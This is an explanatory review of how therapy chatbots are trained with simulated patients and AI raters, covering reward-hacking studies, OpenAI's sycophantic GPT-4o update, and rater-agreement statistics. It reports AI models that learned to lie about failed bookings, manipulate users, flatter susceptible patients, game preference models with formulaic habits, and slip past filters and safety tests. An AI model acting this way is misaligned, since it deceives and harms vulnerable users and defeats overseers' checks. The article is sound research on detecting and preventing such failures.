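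Filtering backfired most clearly in the booking setting, where the tool always failed and users disliked hearing about errors. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to lie that it had made the booking, but with one it learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the destination. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions said that users couldn't see the error messages and that hiding them was deceptive. The researchers saw this shift to subtler manipulation in booking, not in therapy, but a therapy chatbot might similarly stop approving of a patient's drinking and steer the conversation away from it instead.

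Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The researchers used one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes its quiz answers or its opinion of a piece of work to suit the user. The harmful models' scores often barely changed, and the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. This isn't surprising, because a quiz question has none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved the test scores, but the harmful therapy replies continued.

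Having the model write out its reasoning before replying didn't help much either, and that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. AI raters could recognize the harmful therapy replies when they saw conversations like those in training. A developer should therefore test a therapy chatbot with the kinds of patients it trained on, including those most eager for approval, and compare the advice it gives to patients who differ only in how eager they are.

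### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure happened with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the accountant example, a new reward that adds 0.3 to reassuring conversations would have the same effect as the biased rater. The clicks can accurately record what users liked and still make the model more sycophantic.

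OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It hasn't published a test that separates the effects, so we don't know how much of the problem came from the clicks. OpenAI's account also doesn't mention the selective targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

The failure of the company's checks is better documented. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. Their approval was a weak check, because users will probably approve of a model trained partly on what users like. OpenAI now treats such behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression.

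Not all users who notice sycophancy object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10% of users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy expressed positive feelings and about 9% expressed serious concern, often that it validated harmful thoughts. Some users saw the constant support as a form of therapy, and a developer would not have learned of the problem from their satisfaction scores.

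### What counselling models learn

The best evidence from counselling itself comes from the company Sword Health. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply in real, anonymized conversations. The reward came from a preference model fitted to the choices of clinical psychologists. They use "reward hacking" to mean raising the reward without improving the replies.

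In MindEval, a test of chatbot quality, an AI rater scores conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. The reward kept rising throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the version that scored best on MindEval.

By the end of training, about 60% of the model's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. The model also asked several questions at once, gave patients lists of options, explained the science behind simple exercises and told patients what they had realized before the patients said it themselves. Over 90% of its replies showed at least one of 20 such habits, and the average reply showed more than four.

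Many of these habits are harmless in a single reply. A psychologist comparing two answers might reasonably prefer the one that explains an exercise, and couldn't know that the model would explain every exercise to everyone. Labels for single replies don't capture how tiresome a habit becomes with repetition.

The decline was also uneven across measures. From the model's best point to the last quarter of training, its average score for natural, unformulaic communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. The drop in communication accounts for about half of the total decline.

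Two remedies failed. The first was training on up to four replies per conversation, with a simulated patient answering in between, so that the preference model could see the repetition. The MindEval score still rose and then fell. The second was adding about 15,000 comparisons that taught the preference model to reject the known habits. The new preference model matched the psychologists' choices 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the old one, and the counselling model mostly learned different habits that exploited it. A preference model's accuracy on existing replies is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work in training.

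A third remedy worked better. Every five training steps, another language model, GLM 5.2, read a sample of replies and looked for bad habits that seemed to earn high rewards. It could add one habit at a time to a list, and a smaller model checked every reply against that list:

R = preference model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the reply

With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In one conversation, a patient says all they can do is pray. The model trained without penalties praises prayer, lists the patient's troubles and asks if they want to talk about something else. The model trained with penalties asks what the patient prays for when they think about their grandfather.

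GLM 5.2 also played the patients and rated the conversations in MindEval, which could have favoured the model it had helped to train. Ratings of the same conversations by two other AI models showed the same pattern, with at least as large an advantage for the penalties. No clinician rated the results, though, and some of the listed habits aren't clearly faults. Therapists often restate what a patient has said, and CBT therapists routinely explain why an exercise might help. A penalty written by an AI model can replace the preference model's biases with those of the model that wrote it, so a psychologist should probably review the list.

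Two other experiments suggest that the type of rater matters. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained a model for empathetic conversation, training remained stable with a generative reward model but led to severe reward hacking with one that outputs a single number. Pass-or-fail rewards also helped, perhaps because a slight preference for a style then matters only when it turns a fail into a pass.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained on a small Qwen model's ratings learned to write very long, excessively polite replies full of repeated affirmation. A reward based on length led to new tricks. The tricks worked less well on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, but no model had trained on Claude's ratings. Each rater may have its own weaknesses, which become visible only after a model has trained against it.

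TherapyGym is the main counterexample, since neither its tests for simple tricks nor its clinicians' ratings showed this kind of decline. According to Huang and colleagues, the untrained model often fell back on general validation, and training replaced some of this with structured CBT. A rubric for particular skills may reward empty warmth less than an overall preference does. The training was also fairly short, and Baldo and colleagues' model improved too before it got worse.

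A model can also pick up habits from simulated patients. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, found that their trained model took a median of 60 turns to interview psychiatrists playing patients, compared with 8 for the untrained model. The trained model improved significantly on every clinical skill except fostering the relationship. A thorough history takes time, but if simulated patients never tire of questions, training does little to discourage long interviews.

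### Relief now or improvement later

Even accurate ratings can train a therapy chatbot to do the wrong thing if they measure only how the patient feels at the end of the session.

Suppose a man with health anxiety asks a chatbot whether his headache could be a brain tumour, although his doctor has already ruled one out. The chatbot tells him he is fine, and he feels better. Cognitive behavioural therapists generally expect this relief to keep the anxiety going. It rewards him for asking, and he never finds out that he could have coped with the doubt, so he soon asks again. A therapist would be more likely to help him put up with the uncertainty, which is unpleasant at first.

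In an invented example, his distress starts at 70 out of 100. Reassurance lowers it to 30 by the end of the conversation, but a week later it is back at 70. Practice in tolerating doubt lowers it only to 60 that day, but to 35 after two months. A reward based on relief during the session would be 40 points for reassurance and 10 for the better treatment, so training would reinforce reassurance even though every measurement was correct.

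A reward based only on a ten-turn conversation can't account for what happens two months later. Giving more weight to the patient's last few messages doesn't help, because the harm starts after the conversation ends.

This problem is particularly direct in *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). *RLVER* used the simulated user's emotion score at the end of a conversation of at most ten turns as the reward, and told the model to improve its friend's mood or become closer to that friend. The model's average score on a test with similar simulated users rose from 13.3 to as much as 79.2 out of 100. The researchers argue that a wide variety of users and rule-based emotion scores reduce reward hacking. They may, but the score still doesn't reflect anything that happens after the conversation ends.

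Wang and colleagues also noticed that models trained without writing out their reasoning tended to settle on stock phrases such as "You're not alone". Such phrases may be fine for a friend who has had a bad day, but they are of little use to someone who needs to face a fear.

Other papers raise similar concerns, though they offer more argument than measurement. *Position* (2026), which favours optimizing language models for people's well-being, argues that short-term ratings teach models to confuse supporting a person with endorsing their beliefs. It cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming a user's developing delusion even though the user was frightened or unsure about it. *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on chatbots for autism intervention, cites work suggesting that too much empathy can please users for a while but make them dependent.

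One response is to reward different things as the conversation develops. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes new scoring criteria for each turn, so a chatbot could get credit for comforting someone at first and for challenging them later. This method improved scores on three tests of emotional support. The paper warns that such a reward can also make a chatbot more persuasive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

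Scoring the therapist's skills instead of the patient's mood also gives some protection. On the CTRS, a therapist can earn points for a question that leaves the patient uncomfortable, because the scale reflects clinicians' views of what helps in the long run. But a single comforting answer to a frightened patient may not lose points on a scale designed for CBT in general, and an AI rater biased toward warmth may even reward it.

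A developer could also simulate the following weeks and base the reward on how the patient is doing at the end. The simulated patient would then have to become more anxious after repeated reassurance, as a real one might. A language model that tends to play patients who recover quickly is unlikely to do this unprompted, so the developer would have to write the effect into the simulation. The therapy model would learn the developer's theory of anxiety, including any mistakes in it.

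## Do gains made in simulation carry over to people?

A model can get better at talking to simulated patients without getting better at talking to people. Only conversations with people can show whether it has done both, and some human evaluations don't include them. TherapyGym's clinicians rated conversations in which a language model played the patient. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot for emotional support, people ranked three systems on 50 cases, but GPT-5 played the person seeking support. Such rankings can't show how a chatbot would do with someone who reacts differently from GPT-5.

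In two experiments from 2026, people talked with models trained in simulation. A team led by Google DeepMind trained a psychiatric interviewer on simulated patients, then tested it with psychiatrists who acted as patients. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had members of the public choose between the copies.

### How Google DeepMind trained a psychiatric interviewer

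Schmidgall and colleagues trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to conduct intake interviews by text. After questioning the patient, the model submits a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up.

A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the training cases. For each one, a program drew a condition, weighted by how common it is, and then the patient's background and personality. Gemini filled in the rest, including the medical history, the correct diagnosis, the recommended treatment and rules about what the patient reveals. About half the patients also had a trait that made them harder to interview, such as poor insight into their illness. Of 50,000 requested cases, 48,243 passed automated checks. No clinician reviewed them individually, so the model trained on them may have learned from some wrong diagnoses.

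These cases made up 48% of the training. Most of the rest were general medical consultations, which help the model retain information about physical illnesses that look psychiatric, such as an overactive thyroid that causes anxiety. Another 2% were cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

Gemini 3 Flash played the patients. Before each reply, it assessed how well the interviewer was doing and updated two hidden settings, the patient's mood (such as anxious or frustrated) and how reliably the patient answered (for instance truthfully, forgetfully or by playing things down). A separate request to the same model then produced the reply.

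In one of the test cases, a 27-year-old software developer needs psychiatric clearance after emailing his company's executives a plan to restructure it. He is hostile and wants a signature. If asked directly, he says he sleeps an hour or two a night and trades shares at 3 a.m. High-dose steroids, which he started taking two weeks ago, caused his mania, but he mentions them only if the interviewer acknowledges his frustration and gives a medical reason for the questions. Lithium, a common treatment for mania, would be risky with his blood pressure medication.

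Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated the interviews, and GRPO reinforced the better ones. Apart from upper and lower limits, the reward is:

R = 3C − P₁ − P₂ − E

C is a clinical score from 0 to 1. About half of it depends on diagnosis and management, so a model can't earn a high reward through warmth alone. P₁ is the largest penalty for a clinical error: 3 for a dangerous treatment, and 2 for inventing facts, announcing a plan too early or settling on a diagnosis too soon. P₂ is the largest penalty for a safety failure: 2 for missing a warning sign or crossing a professional boundary, and 1.5 for missing a critical question or underestimating how urgently the patient needs care. E covers technical errors and long interviews. The penalty for length starts at 30 turns and reaches 1 at 40.

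Safety counts for much more here than in TherapyGym's reward. An interview with an excellent clinical score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.7 if it misses a warning sign, while one with a mediocre score of 0.4 and no penalties receives 1.2. One drawback of using only the largest penalty is that once an interview has missed a critical question, underestimating the urgency adds no further penalty, although it can still lower the clinical score.

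### The test with psychiatrists

A panel of 54 psychiatrists checked and corrected a separate set of cases and approved 127, of which the researchers used 60 for the human test. Thirty-two psychiatrists, some of whom had helped check cases months earlier, served as standardized patients. The same psychiatrist played each case twice by text chat, at least 48 hours apart, once with the trained model and once with the untrained one, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both models had the same detailed instructions, including to ask one question at a time and take a full history before deciding anything, so a difference in prompts can't explain the results.

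Fifteen members of the panel who hadn't played patients then rated the transcripts on 18 clinical skills and four aspects of the diagnosis. Each transcript had one rater, and nobody rated both transcripts of a pair. The trained model got the higher total in 46 of the 60 pairs (77%), far more than chance would produce. Skills marked "not applicable" counted as zero, which may have favoured longer interviews, but averaging only the rated skills changed the count by just one pair.

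The average clinical skills score rose from 2.32 to 3.04 on a five-point scale where 3 is satisfactory. The raters considered the list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68% of the trained model's interviews and 33% of the untrained model's.

The psychiatrists who played the patients also found that the trained model communicated better. It met 82% of the items on their checklist, such as encouraging the patient to take part, compared with 65% for the untrained model. Their overall ratings of the consultation rose only from 2.79 to 3.01 out of 5, which could be due to chance.

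### What the trained model still missed

The table shows how often each model fell short. The researchers measured the first two failures in the human test and the others with simulated patients, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the rater.

| Failure | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan incomplete or missing | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Recommended tests incomplete or missing | 71.7% | 50.0% |
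| At least one critical question missed | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Urgency underestimated | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| Warning sign missed | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Dangerous treatment recommended | 6.2% | 0.8% |

The 60.6% figure sounds worse than it is, because omitting even one item from a checklist of 7 to 12 counts as a failure. Underestimating urgency is more serious. In 33 (12.9%) of 256 cases written to provoke mistakes, the trained model didn't direct a patient in crisis to emergency or urgent care. Typically the patient had hidden the danger in a routine-sounding medical story. Some of the 256 cases tested other things, such as whether the model could be made to reveal its safety instructions, so the failure rate among true emergencies is probably higher.

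Omissions are also hard to catch afterwards. A filter can block a dangerous prescription, but not a model's failure to ask the question that would have revealed the danger. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that software keep an interview open until the model has covered a safety checklist, and that a clinician verify the result. They don't consider the system ready to work on its own.

Training more than halved missed emergencies in simulation. The human test didn't measure them separately, so we don't know whether training would do the same with human patients.

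### Why the gain looks larger in simulation

Schmidgall and colleagues measured the benefit of training in three ways on the same 60 cases. Psychiatrists rated the interviews with human patients, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same transcripts. Gemini also rated new interviews in which the simulator from training played the patients. To compare the results, the researchers calculated a standardized gain:

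standardized gain = average difference between the two models' scores / standard deviation of those differences

| | Human patients, psychiatrists rate | Human patients, AI rates | Simulated patients, AI rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.71 | 1.48 | 2.11 |
| History and assessment | 0.88 | 1.29 | 2.15 |
| Relationship and communication | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| Diagnosis | 0.55 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
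| Management | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The overall gain doubles when the AI rater replaces the psychiatrists and, for a different reason, grows further when simulated patients replace the human ones.

Gemini and the psychiatrists scored the same transcripts, so the rise in the standardized gain from 0.71 to 1.48 must come from the rating. Gemini was not necessarily twice as generous to the trained model, because a standardized gain also rises when the differences between the two models vary less from case to case. Gemini rated every transcript, whereas different psychiatrists rated the two transcripts in each pair. The psychiatrists' scores therefore also varied with how strict each rater was, which could hide or exaggerate a real improvement.

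In an invented example, training improves scores by 0.7 points on average, and the improvement varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5. A perfectly consistent rater would find a standardized gain of 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. Now suppose that differences between raters add a random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Each comparison includes two such errors:

0.7 / √(0.5² + 0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.71

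The standardized gain has halved, although the average improvement is the same.

Something similar seems to have happened here, judging by the published averages. The psychiatrists' scores for clinical skills rose by 0.73 points, or 18% of the range from 1 to 5. Gemini's clinical scores for the same transcripts rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scales cover somewhat different skills, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement in Gemini's scores doesn't seem to be much bigger. The main difference is that its scores varied less. Some of the psychiatrists' extra variation could still be real, if they noticed weak interviews that Gemini didn't detect. A second psychiatrist's rating of each transcript would have helped settle this.

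Gemini's scores may also have been slightly biased towards the trained model, since Gemini had supplied the rewards in training. Its scores tended to rise with how much longer the trained model's interview was than the untrained model's (a correlation of 0.41). The correlation was only 0.18 for psychiatrists' scores.

The rise from 1.48 to 2.11 comes from a larger average gain, which grew from 0.21 to 0.34 when simulated patients replaced the psychiatrists and the AI rater stayed the same. The untrained model scored 0.10 higher with simulated patients, and the trained model scored 0.23 higher. Simulated patients therefore seem easier for both models, especially the one that had practised with them.

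The results for individual skills fit this explanation. Switching to simulated patients doubled the standardized gain in relationship and communication, where the patient's reactions matter most. It made no difference to the gain in management, which depends more on medical knowledge.

The trained model's interviews were also much longer with psychiatrists than in simulation, with a median of 60 turns compared to 16. The untrained model took 8 turns in both settings. The psychiatrists may have revealed less in each answer. Training penalized interviews over 30 turns, so the model probably had little practice with interviews as long as most of those it held with people. The human test also used a different chat interface, and the researchers didn't separate its effect from that of the patients. Some of the difference in length and scores may therefore be unrelated to how realistic the simulated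 patients were.

### Which cases improved?

The simulation was poor at showing where training had helped. For each case, the researchers calculated how much better the trained model did than the untrained one. These improvements had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the simulation and the human test, and 0.14 when Gemini rated both sets of conversations. The correlation was 0.40 when Gemini and the psychiatrists rated the same transcripts, so most of the mismatch seems to come from the difference between simulated and human patients.

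Chance also contributed, because repeated simulations of the same case agreed only moderately on how much training had helped, and a single psychiatrist's rating is imprecise. Still, a developer who used this simulation to find the cases that need more work would often have chosen the wrong ones.

The mismatch was worst for relationship and communication skills, which matter even more in therapy than in an intake interview. For these skills, the correlation between the trained model's scores with simulated patients and its scores with psychiatrists was only 0.09, compared with 0.62 for history and assessment. More than half of its scores with simulated patients were near the maximum, which partly explains the low correlation but also means that the simulated patients were no longer a demanding test.

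The gain was smaller when OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna rated the simulated interviews for all 127 cases. On a scale from 0 to 1 that includes penalties, the trained model led by 0.165, compared with 0.270 when Gemini was the rater. The lead shrank by about a quarter for the easy cases and by more than half for the hard ones. GPT-5.6-Luna may be stricter, or the trained model may have learned habits that Gemini in particular rates highly. The researchers didn't have GPT-5.6-Luna rate the interviews with psychiatrists, so we can't tell whether its ratings would have been closer to the human ones.

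### Remaining doubts about the human test

A psychiatrist who chats with one model for 8 turns and with another for 60 will notice that they differ, and may guess which one had the extra training. This could have affected the ratings from the psychiatrists who played the patients. It is less of a problem for the transcript raters, who never saw both interviews of a pair.

The role sheets are a bigger concern because they gave the psychiatrists rules similar to those the simulated patients followed. They told the psychiatrists which facts to volunteer, which to give only when asked directly, and which to reveal only after the interviewer had earned their trust. A model that has learned to acknowledge a patient's frustration before asking about medication will do well with anyone who follows such rules. A real patient might stay silent anyway, or might not realize that the steroids matter.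 The psychiatrists may also have described symptoms in an unusually orderly, textbook way, as Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge.

The study also doesn't show how much the simulated patients contributed. The trained model learned from a detailed rubric as well as from the conversations, and the researchers didn't train a version on the rubric without a simulated patient. The human test shows that the method as a whole worked, but a simpler one might also have taught the model to ask more questions.

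### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolated the simulated user's effect on the training of a general-purpose assistant. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO in conversations of up to five exchanges, and two AI raters scored each whole conversation from 0 to 10. Only the simulated user differed between copies, while the starting model, raters and scoring guide stayed the same.

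The simplest simulated user was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Its prompt gave it a goal and told it to play a human who puts in little effort, makes vague requests and occasionally makes mistakes. A second version started each conversation with a real person's opening message. A third also had a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who wants short answers.

The last simulated user was the same Qwen model after fine-tuning, or further training, on the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. This trained it to predict what people write next, including when they end the conversation. It also started from real opening messages.

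In one test, 283 people each held a conversation of at least five turns about a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement. At every turn they chose between side-by-side replies from two unnamed assistants, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate test, three other AI raters judged replies to 1,024 difficult requests from WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, where 50% means no improvement.

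| Simulated user during training | People | AI raters on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model, real opening messages | not tested | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model, real opening messages and personas | not tested | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, real opening messages | 58.1% | 68.4% |

Participants had no preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the simplest role-player. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user to both, and chose it over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. They often described its replies as more natural and personal, though some found them too long.

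The human test doesn't show that fine-tuning alone made the difference, because only the fine-tuned user started from real opening messages. On WildBench, those messages account for about a third of the gap between the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned user. When both users started from real messages, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned one still won 60% of the time. This is good evidence for fine-tuning, but it comes from AI raters.

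The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with only real opening messages in 51.0% of comparisons, which is too close to 50% to count as an improvement.

Suh and colleagues also replaced the role-player that used personas with newer, larger Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the resulting assistants were no better. A larger model may write more fluently without behaving more like a person. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers.

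A larger model did help when the simulated user was fine-tuned. The trained assistant beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time when the simulated user had 14 billion parameters and 75.0% when it had 32 billion. A larger model seems to learn more from real conversations, which a role-playing model isn't trained on.

Each assistant in the human test came from a single training run, which is a weakness because the margins of error cover differences between participants but not chance variation between training runs. The assistants' consistent order across the tests makes chance a less likely explanation.

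### High scores with other simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users that weren't part of its training. The table shows average scores out of 100 from the two AI raters used in training.

| Simulated user during the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with simplest role-player | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
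| Role-player with real opening messages | 63.3 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with real opening messages and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user, from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the simplest role-player improved by roughly 12 to 20 points, depending on the simulated user, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. This may be partly because the raters that scored the simulated conversations were the ones it had trained on. The conversations with people were also all about writing, while the simulated ones covered many subjects. Even so, the result shows that an assistant can improve greatly with several unfamiliar simulators without improving with people.

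This weakens one of the more reassuring results from TherapyGym, the higher scores with two simulated patients that Huang and colleagues hadn't used in training. The Berkeley team's assistant showed the same kind of gain across simulators but failed to impress people. TherapyGym's clinicians confirmed the improvement with its original simulated patient, so it wasn't just an artifact of the rater, but that doesn't show whether human patients would bring out the same skills.

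The two trained assistants were almost tied when tested with the simplest role-player but nearly 10 points apart with the fine-tuned user, and people ranked them in the same order. A developer choosing between two therapy models could therefore learn more by testing them with a simulated patient based on real conversations than with another role-player.

### Why did role-playing work for the interviewer?

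Google's simulated patient was also a role-playing model that hadn't been fine-tuned on real patients. The interviewer's gains still carried over to people, but the gains of the assistant trained with the simplest role-player didn't.

The task is probably part of the reason, because much of an intake interview is standard procedure. An interviewer should ask every patient about medication, family history and past illnesses, and the untrained model often stopped before it had. A simulated patient doesn't need to be very realistic for a model to learn to ask these questions. Writing a good blog post depends more on noticing what a particular person wants. On WildBench, the choice between the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned user made a large difference for creative writing but no clear difference for mathematics and programming.

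The two systems were also trained on different rewards. The interviewer's rewards came from a clinical rubric and an answer key for each case, and the psychiatrists who rated the transcripts also used an answer key, so the human test measured much of what training had rewarded. The writing assistant was rewarded with a general score for quality, then tested by having people pick the replies they preferred. The closest equivalent to that test in the psychiatric study is the general rating from the psychiatrists who played the patients, which didn't clearly improve.

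Google's simulated patient was also more elaborate than the simplest role-player, with hidden facts, changing moods and sometimes untruthful answers. These features may have made it realistic enough to be useful. Personas had a weak effect in the Berkeley study, which is a reason for doubt, but a one-line persona changes a conversation less than a patient who withholds a key fact. To test whether the features mattered, Schmidgall and colleagues would have had to train a second interviewer with a plainer patient.

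Some baselines had more room for improvement than others. The baseline interviewer had obvious faults, such as stopping after 8 turns, while some participants in the writing study liked the untrained assistant because it was brief and direct.

Finally, the people had different roles. The psychiatrists followed scripts that resembled the training cases. The participants in the writing study picked a topic from a list, but wrote their own messages and judged the replies by their own taste. The writing study was the harder test of transfer because its participants were less like anything in the assistant's training.

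The two studies differ in so many ways that they can't show which difference mattered most. The interviewer's 77% and the assistant's 58% also don't show that the interviewer's training worked better, because the first figure is based on experts' scores for whole interviews and the second on preferences for single replies.

### What can developers of therapy chatbots expect?

Therapy involves both kinds of task. Setting an agenda and assigning homework resemble the standard parts of an intake interview, so practice with role-playing patients may well help with them. Deciding when to question the accountant's belief that everyone thinks she is useless depends on how she reacts, so the writing study is more relevant to that decision. It suggests that a model should practise with something closer to real patients.

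Fine-tuning a simulated patient would require real therapy conversations, which are hard to get and raise the consent problems described earlier. General chat data is a poor substitute. UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator fine-tuned on conversations from the same collection the Berkeley team used, scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to people in Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks. The best prompted model scored 76, and people compared with other people scored about 93. Someone asking ChatGPT for help with an essay behaves differently from a customer with a cancelled flight, and presumably even more differently from a patient who is ashamed of drinking.

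Even a simulator that learned from real therapy how patients answer their therapists might become less realistic during training, because the chatbot may start saying things that those therapists never said. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing for only a few turns. This limits how far the simulation can drift, but makes it harder for the chatbot to learn to ask questions that only help much later.

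A developer with real conversations may not always need a simulated user. In another comparison, the Berkeley team gave the assistant the beginnings of real conversations and rewarded it only for its next reply. On WildBench, this worked about as well as training with the fine-tuned user and better than training with any of the role-players. WildBench favours this method because it also tests a single reply to a fixed conversation. When simulated users continued the conversation, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored slightly higher than the one trained on single replies. For therapy, the simpler method might teach a model to respond well to what a patient has just said, but not to plan a session.

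Neither human test involved anyone in treatment. The psychiatrists acted out symptoms they didn't have, so they could judge how well the model interviewed them but not whether its advice would have helped. Trials of therapy chatbots with real patients are relevant here only if the chatbot was trained with simulated patients and AI ratings. Even then, comparing the chatbot with a waiting list would show only whether the chatbot helps. To find out whether the training helped, the trial would also need a group of patients using a version of the chatbot that lacked this training.

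## How can AI-produced labels be checked?

Developers can't run a trial every time they change a reward, so they mostly compare the AI rater's labels with clinicians' labels. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Define the judgement so narrowly that two clinicians would look for the same thing. "Does the therapist respond well to risk?" is too vague. "When the patient hints at suicide, does the therapist ask about it in the next reply?" is better.
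2. Have at least three clinicians separately label the same sample of conversations, without knowing which model produced them or how the AI rater scored them.
3. Measure how well the clinicians agree with each other. If they barely agree, rewrite the definition or leave the judgement out of the reward.
4. Compare the AI rater with the clinicians on the same conversations, using the same measure.
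5. Test whether the AI rater's scores stay the same after irrelevant changes to a conversation and fall after someone adds a real mistake.
6. Repeat the comparison during training, with new conversations from the current version of the model.

For GRPO, the sample should include complete groups, such as all four conversations with the accountant, because training depends on how the rater ranks the conversations within a group. A developer who uses some of the labelled conversations to improve the rater's prompt needs a separate set to measure the rater's accuracy.

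### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It is usually higher than agreement corrected for chance. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), people who compared chatbot answers agreed 82.7% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was 0.478. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which an AI rater and human experts had 80% raw agreement and a kappa (a measure of chance-corrected agreement) of 0.59.

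Cohen's kappa, the measure behind many of the figures in earlier sections, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave every answer at the same rate but ignored the case. Google DeepMind's intake study included 60 pairs of interviews with psychiatrists playing patients. For each pair, Schmidgall and colleagues recorded whether the AI rater preferred the trained model and whether the psychiatrist who read the transcripts did.

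| | Psychiatrist preferred trained model | Psychiatrist did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater preferred trained model | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| AI rater did not | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 46 | 14 | 60 |

The raters agreed on 41 of 60 pairs, or 68.3%. Chance agreement comes from the totals:

(55/60 × 46/60) + (5/60 × 14/60) = 0.722

kappa = (0.683 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = −0.14

So the AI rater and the psychiatrists agreed slightly less often than unrelated raters with the same totals would. But this result depends on only five pairs, the ones where the AI rater preferred the untrained model. The psychiatrists disagreed with it on all five, which would happen about a quarter of the time if the two sets of preferences were unrelated. With the same totals, kappa would have been −0.02 if they had agreed on one of the five and 0.10 if they had agreed on two.

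### Lopsided totals

When one answer is very common, chance agreement is high, which limits how high kappa can go. Given the totals in the table, the highest kappa possible between the AI rater and the psychiatrists was only 0.46. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that kappa can mislead once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases. In most safety judgements, one answer accounts for far more than 60%.

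Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, found extreme gaps between raw agreement and kappa among clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. In one case, two clinicians assessed ten patients for dependent personality disorder. They agreed that nine didn't have it and disagreed about the tenth, so their raw agreement was 90%, but their kappa was 0.

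The researchers recommend Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × q × (1 − q)

Here q is the proportion of patients given one of the two answers, averaged over both raters. For the ten patients, q is 0.95 for "no", so chance agreement falls from 0.90 to 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

AC1 is less sensitive to lopsided totals, but a high value can be misleading too. None of the ten patients was diagnosed by both clinicians, so the data can't show whether the clinicians would recognize the disorder in the same people. For the 60 interview pairs, AC1 is 0.57, which is much higher than the kappa of −0.14 but below the value of about 0.62 that two raters with the same totals and completely unrelated preferences would get.

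Researchers disagree about which measures of agreement to report. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses raw agreement, AC1 and other measures instead of kappa for deliberately lopsided samples. Afrasyab reports both kappa and AC1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest using at least two measures and warn against applying the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial", to AC1.

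I would publish the four counts, because readers can calculate either measure from them. No formula can make up for having only five informative cases, so a developer who wants to know whether a rater recognizes bad interviews needs to include more of them.

### Choosing a measure for scores

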